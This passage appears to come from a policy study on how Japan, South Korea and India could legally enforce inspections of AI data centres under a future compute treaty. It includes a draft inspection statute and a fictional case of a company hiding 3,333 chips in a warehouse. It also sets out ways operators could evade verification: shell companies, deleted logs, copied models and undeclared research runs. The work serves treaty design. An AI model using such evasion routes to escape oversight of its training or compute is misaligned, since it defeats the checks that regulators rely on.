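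Japan's law on critical economic security information, in force since May 2025, limits certain government information about infrastructure and supply chains to people with a security clearance, and punishes leaks with up to five years in prison. Ministries may share the information with foreign governments and international organisations that protect it to the same standard, so a treaty body could qualify. The law covers only information the government has designated, which would leave out most of a company's own secrets. Export control could be the larger obstacle, because under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, showing controlled technical data to a non-resident can require a licence even within Japan.

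The three countries' privacy laws also treat disclosure to an inspector differently. Training records may contain customers' personal data.

- In Japan, a business may pass on personal data without consent if a law requires it, so an inspection statute would supply its own exception.
- In South Korea, an exception covers data that a foreign government or international organisation needs for carrying out a treaty, but only public institutions can use it. SK could not.
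- In India, a business may process personal data to meet a legal duty to disclose information to the Indian state. An inspector from an international organisation is not part of the state.

Network taps raise a further problem in a data centre that also serves the public. Most of the traffic between chips in a training run is numbers, but the same building may also handle private messages to a chatbot. South Korea punishes illegal interception of communications with one to ten years in prison, and Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications.

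A company that owns a building may also be unable to give inspectors access. It may rent locked rooms to a customer who owns the chips and holds the encryption keys, and its contract probably forbids letting outsiders in. Foreign investors may also have legal claims against the government. If inspectors leaked designs belonging to Amazon, the American partner at Ulsan, Amazon could bring an arbitration claim against South Korea under the country's trade agreement with the United States. A government might therefore be more cautious about admitting inspectors to a foreign-owned site than to a domestic one.

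### Drafting an inspection law

A statute for AI facilities could take most of its parts from the nuclear and chemical laws. The draft below states those parts in plain words.

| Part | Draft clause | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Defined object | A covered facility is any group of connected AI chips with the combined performance of at least 1,000 H100s, whoever owns them and wherever they are. | The tonnage thresholds for chemical plants |
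| Register | The regulator keeps a register of covered facilities, with the serial number, owner and location of each chip. | Accounting for nuclear material in all three countries |
| Reporting duty | The operator notifies the regulator before starting a covered facility, reports changes within 30 days and declares each training run that the treaty covers. | Japan's duty to notify nuclear-related manufacturing |
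| Power of entry | A person designated by the inspecting body may enter a covered facility, or any other place the body designates, within the scope of the treaty. | Article 68(8) of Japan's Reactor Regulation Act |
| Escort | An official of the regulator accompanies the inspector and may question staff. | All three countries' entry laws |
| Protection of secrets | The occupier may ask for managed access, and the regulator must pass on the request. Officials who disclose what they learn commit an offence. | Article 7 of the Additional Protocol; section 44 of India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act |
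| Penalty | Refusing, obstructing or misleading an inspector is an offence for the company and for the person responsible. | Article 117 of South Korea's Nuclear Safety Act; section 45 of India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act |

The 1,000-chip threshold is only an illustration. A cluster of that size needs about one megawatt, well below what satellites can reliably detect, so the register would depend on sales records and honest reporting by operators. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would set a much lower threshold, equivalent to 16 H100s, which would cover many university laboratories. A higher threshold is easier to administer, but a company could build just below it. The words "connected" and "whoever owns them" would stop a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting ownership of one cluster among several subsidiaries in the same building.

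South Korea will soon have a legal definition of AI data centres that an inspection law could use. Parliament passed a law to promote these facilities on 7 May 2026, and it should take effect in February 2027, according to Shin & Kim's *Special Act on the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Industry* (2026). Article 2 defines them by equipment and size and leaves the figures to a presidential decree, as Shin & Kim's Korean summary explains. The government could therefore change the figures without a new statute, much as the IAEA's Board can amend the list of activities that Japan's nuclear law refers to. But the law was written to grant permits and support, and companies that want to meet the definition for those benefits would try to avoid it if it brought inspectors.

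Unlike Japan's nuclear law, the reporting clause requires notice before a facility starts. Japan gives manufacturers 30 days after starting to report, which does little harm when a graphite factory will run for decades, but a 60-day AI training run would be half over by then.

The limits in the entry clause would come from a treaty that doesn't exist yet. A government could still pass the domestic parts of the law early and have the power of entry begin when a named treaty takes effect. South Korea amended its atomic energy law ahead of its Additional Protocol, whereas India had no entry law for the first eight years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

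The draft follows existing practice on escorts, so an occupier could still turn inspectors away if no official arrives. Parliament could fix this by requiring the occupier to admit an inspector with valid identification if the regulator confirms the visit electronically. None of the three countries has tried this in its nuclear or chemical laws. The alternative is to station officials near the largest data centres.

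Fines would need to be much larger. At roughly 30,000 dollars a chip, the 3,333 hidden chips would cost about 100 million dollars. Japan's maximum fine for refusing the IAEA and the fines in South Korea's AI Basic Act are all less than the price of one chip. A fine based on the company's turnover, which South Korea's privacy law already uses, would be harder to treat as a business expense. For individual managers, a moderate maximum prison term without a minimum, as in South Korea's nuclear law, seems easier to use than India's one-year minimum for obstructing chemical weapons inspectors.

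Three other clauses have weaker precedents or none. One would make it legal to help an inspector within the scope of the treaty, despite any other secrecy, privacy or export law, and would bar contracts from forbidding that help. Another would put the duty on everyone who controls part of a site, including the landlord, the tenant and the company that holds the encryption keys. The last would apply the duties to the government's own laboratories. Japan's nuclear law exempts the state from penalties, and South Korea's AI Basic Act excludes designated defence systems. Legislators could keep military sites closed to inspectors only if the treaty also excluded them.

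### One hidden cluster under three kinds of law

The treaty requires countries to declare every cluster above 1,000 chips. Suppose a fictional company, Kita Cloud, declares its data centre with 20,000 chips but not the 3,333 chips it runs in a rented warehouse. An analyst at the inspecting body compares sales records with the declaration and finds that Kita received 23,333 chips.

Under a comprehensive treaty and a Japanese-style law, the treaty covered the warehouse from the start, so the government's declaration was wrong whether or not the government knew. The body asks for an explanation, finds it unconvincing and designates the warehouse for inspection. Inspectors arrive with an official from the regulator, and the occupier must admit them or commit an offence, whatever he says is inside. If he refuses, the inspectors can't force their way in, and the government has to satisfy the body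 in some other way.

A law like South Korea's, which covers only people who deal with controlled items or do related research, would give a less certain result. If Kita had rented the warehouse in its own name, the law would apply, since Kita handles controlled chips at its main site. If Kita had used a shell company that claimed to store furniture, inspectors would have to show that the shell company held chips before they had the right to enter and look for them. Japan avoids this problem by letting the treaty body designate "any other place".

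An Indian-type list covers only the facilities that the government chooses. If India had listed Kita's main data centre but not the warehouse, the 3,333 chips would not be a breach. The body could count the chips at the listed site every week and still have no right to ask about chips at unlisted sites.

India's actual nuclear agreement also covers foreign supplies whose terms require safeguards, wherever in India they are held. India imports its advanced AI chips, so if the exporting countries made inspection a condition of sale, a list-based agreement could cover the warehouse after all, and India would have to account for the missing 3,333. This might be the quickest route to inspections in a country that refuses comprehensive ones, just as the promise of uranium and reactors persuaded India to list its power stations. The condition wouldn't apply to chips that India had already bought,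 smuggled chips or any that Indian companies might one day make. The agreement would still bind only the government, so unless Parliament passed an entry law, inspectors would have the same problem as at Surya Atomic's private reactor.

A list also protects less in AI than in nuclear energy. When India put a reactor under safeguards, it could no longer use that reactor's plutonium for weapons, so each listing had some value even while eight reactors stayed outside. But a single unlisted data centre, if large enough, could train a forbidden model even if all the others were listed. The list would then serve mainly to show what happened at the listed sites. Supporters could answer that listing still reduces the computing power available for secret work, particularly if the unlisted sites are few and other countries know how big they are. That argument is reasonable if a treaty caps total computing,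 but weak if it bans a particular kind of model.

### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that uranium and plutonium don't multiply or vanish. The amount that enters a plant must equal the total of what leaves, what stays and what the operator loses, so inspectors know from a shortage that some is missing. This accounting wouldn't work for AI models, because they can be copied. If Kita copied its model to a disk and carried the disk out, the original would still be on the servers and the accounts would show no shortage. India's nuclear agreement keeps plutonium from a listed reactor under safeguards wherever it goes, but nobody could apply that rule to copies of a file.

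Nuclear work also leaves traces that last for years, such as the plutonium particles found in Seoul. A chip keeps no comparable residue after a calculation, and an operator can delete the logs in minutes. Inspectors at an AI facility have no equivalent of environmental sampling yet, so they would need to arrive during the work or have devices already in place.

The lasers at South Korea's atomic energy institute had both legal and illegal uses, as do AI chips, which can train a forbidden model, forecast the weather or answer customers. This weakens the common argument that the many uses of chips are the main difference between AI and nuclear energy. The Additional Protocol deals with such equipment by requiring states to report research and manufacturing even when no uranium is present. An AI law could similarly require chips to be registered whatever their purpose.

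Chips can also be counted more easily than nuclear material, because each chip is a single object with a serial number, while measurements of plutonium in solution have a margin of error. A regulator could weight different models by performance, as the IAEA's effective kilogram weights uranium by enrichment. For example, 5,000 chips at half the speed of an H100 would count as 2,500 H100s.

The weighting would go out of date, though. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be enough for a bomb in 2040, but Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take one eighth as many in two years. A regulator would have to keep lowering its thresholds and so inspect more and smaller sites, and the companies affected would object each time. A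 government can make such changes faster by decree than through parliament.

Electricity is the other strong point of the comparison. A site like Sakai or Ulsan needs a large grid connection, which grid operators, planners and neighbours know about. Governments could weaken this evidence without meaning to. South Korea's new data centre law will exempt certain AI data centres outside the capital region from power-grid impact assessments and set time limits for permits, according to MLex's *South Korea passes special law to speed AI data-center expansion* (2026). The government will still know that these sites exist, because they need permits, but it will have less independent information about how much power they expect to use and when. That could make it harder to check an operator's declared computing against its power demand later.

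None of these strengths would have helped much in the South Korean case of 2000, when government scientists did small-scale work on equipment they had for legal research. Similarly, a team at a national laboratory could spend a month using 300 H100s registered for climate research to develop a training method that a treaty forbids. The register would still list the right number of chips in the right place, and the computer's electricity use would look the same as in any other month.

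South Korea moved nuclear control out of its atomic energy institute in 2004, but its arrangements for AI partly repeat the earlier mistake. The AI Safety Institute, which Article 12 of the AI Basic Act provides for, sits inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government laboratory that does AI research itself. The Safety Institute now does testing and guidance, and access to engineers helps with that. If it also had to keep the register and check the parent institute's declarations, its staff would be checking their own employer. A separate agency with its own budget and a duty to report to the treaty body would cost more, but other countries would find it easier to believe.

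Missing such a project could be acceptable under a treaty that limits only the largest training runs, because 300 chips running for a month at the same 40% efficiency perform about 3 × 10²³ operations, or 0.3% of the South Korean threshold. Under a treaty that restricts research methods, inspectors would need to find such projects, because a method that works on 300 chips can be copied to a cluster of 20,000.
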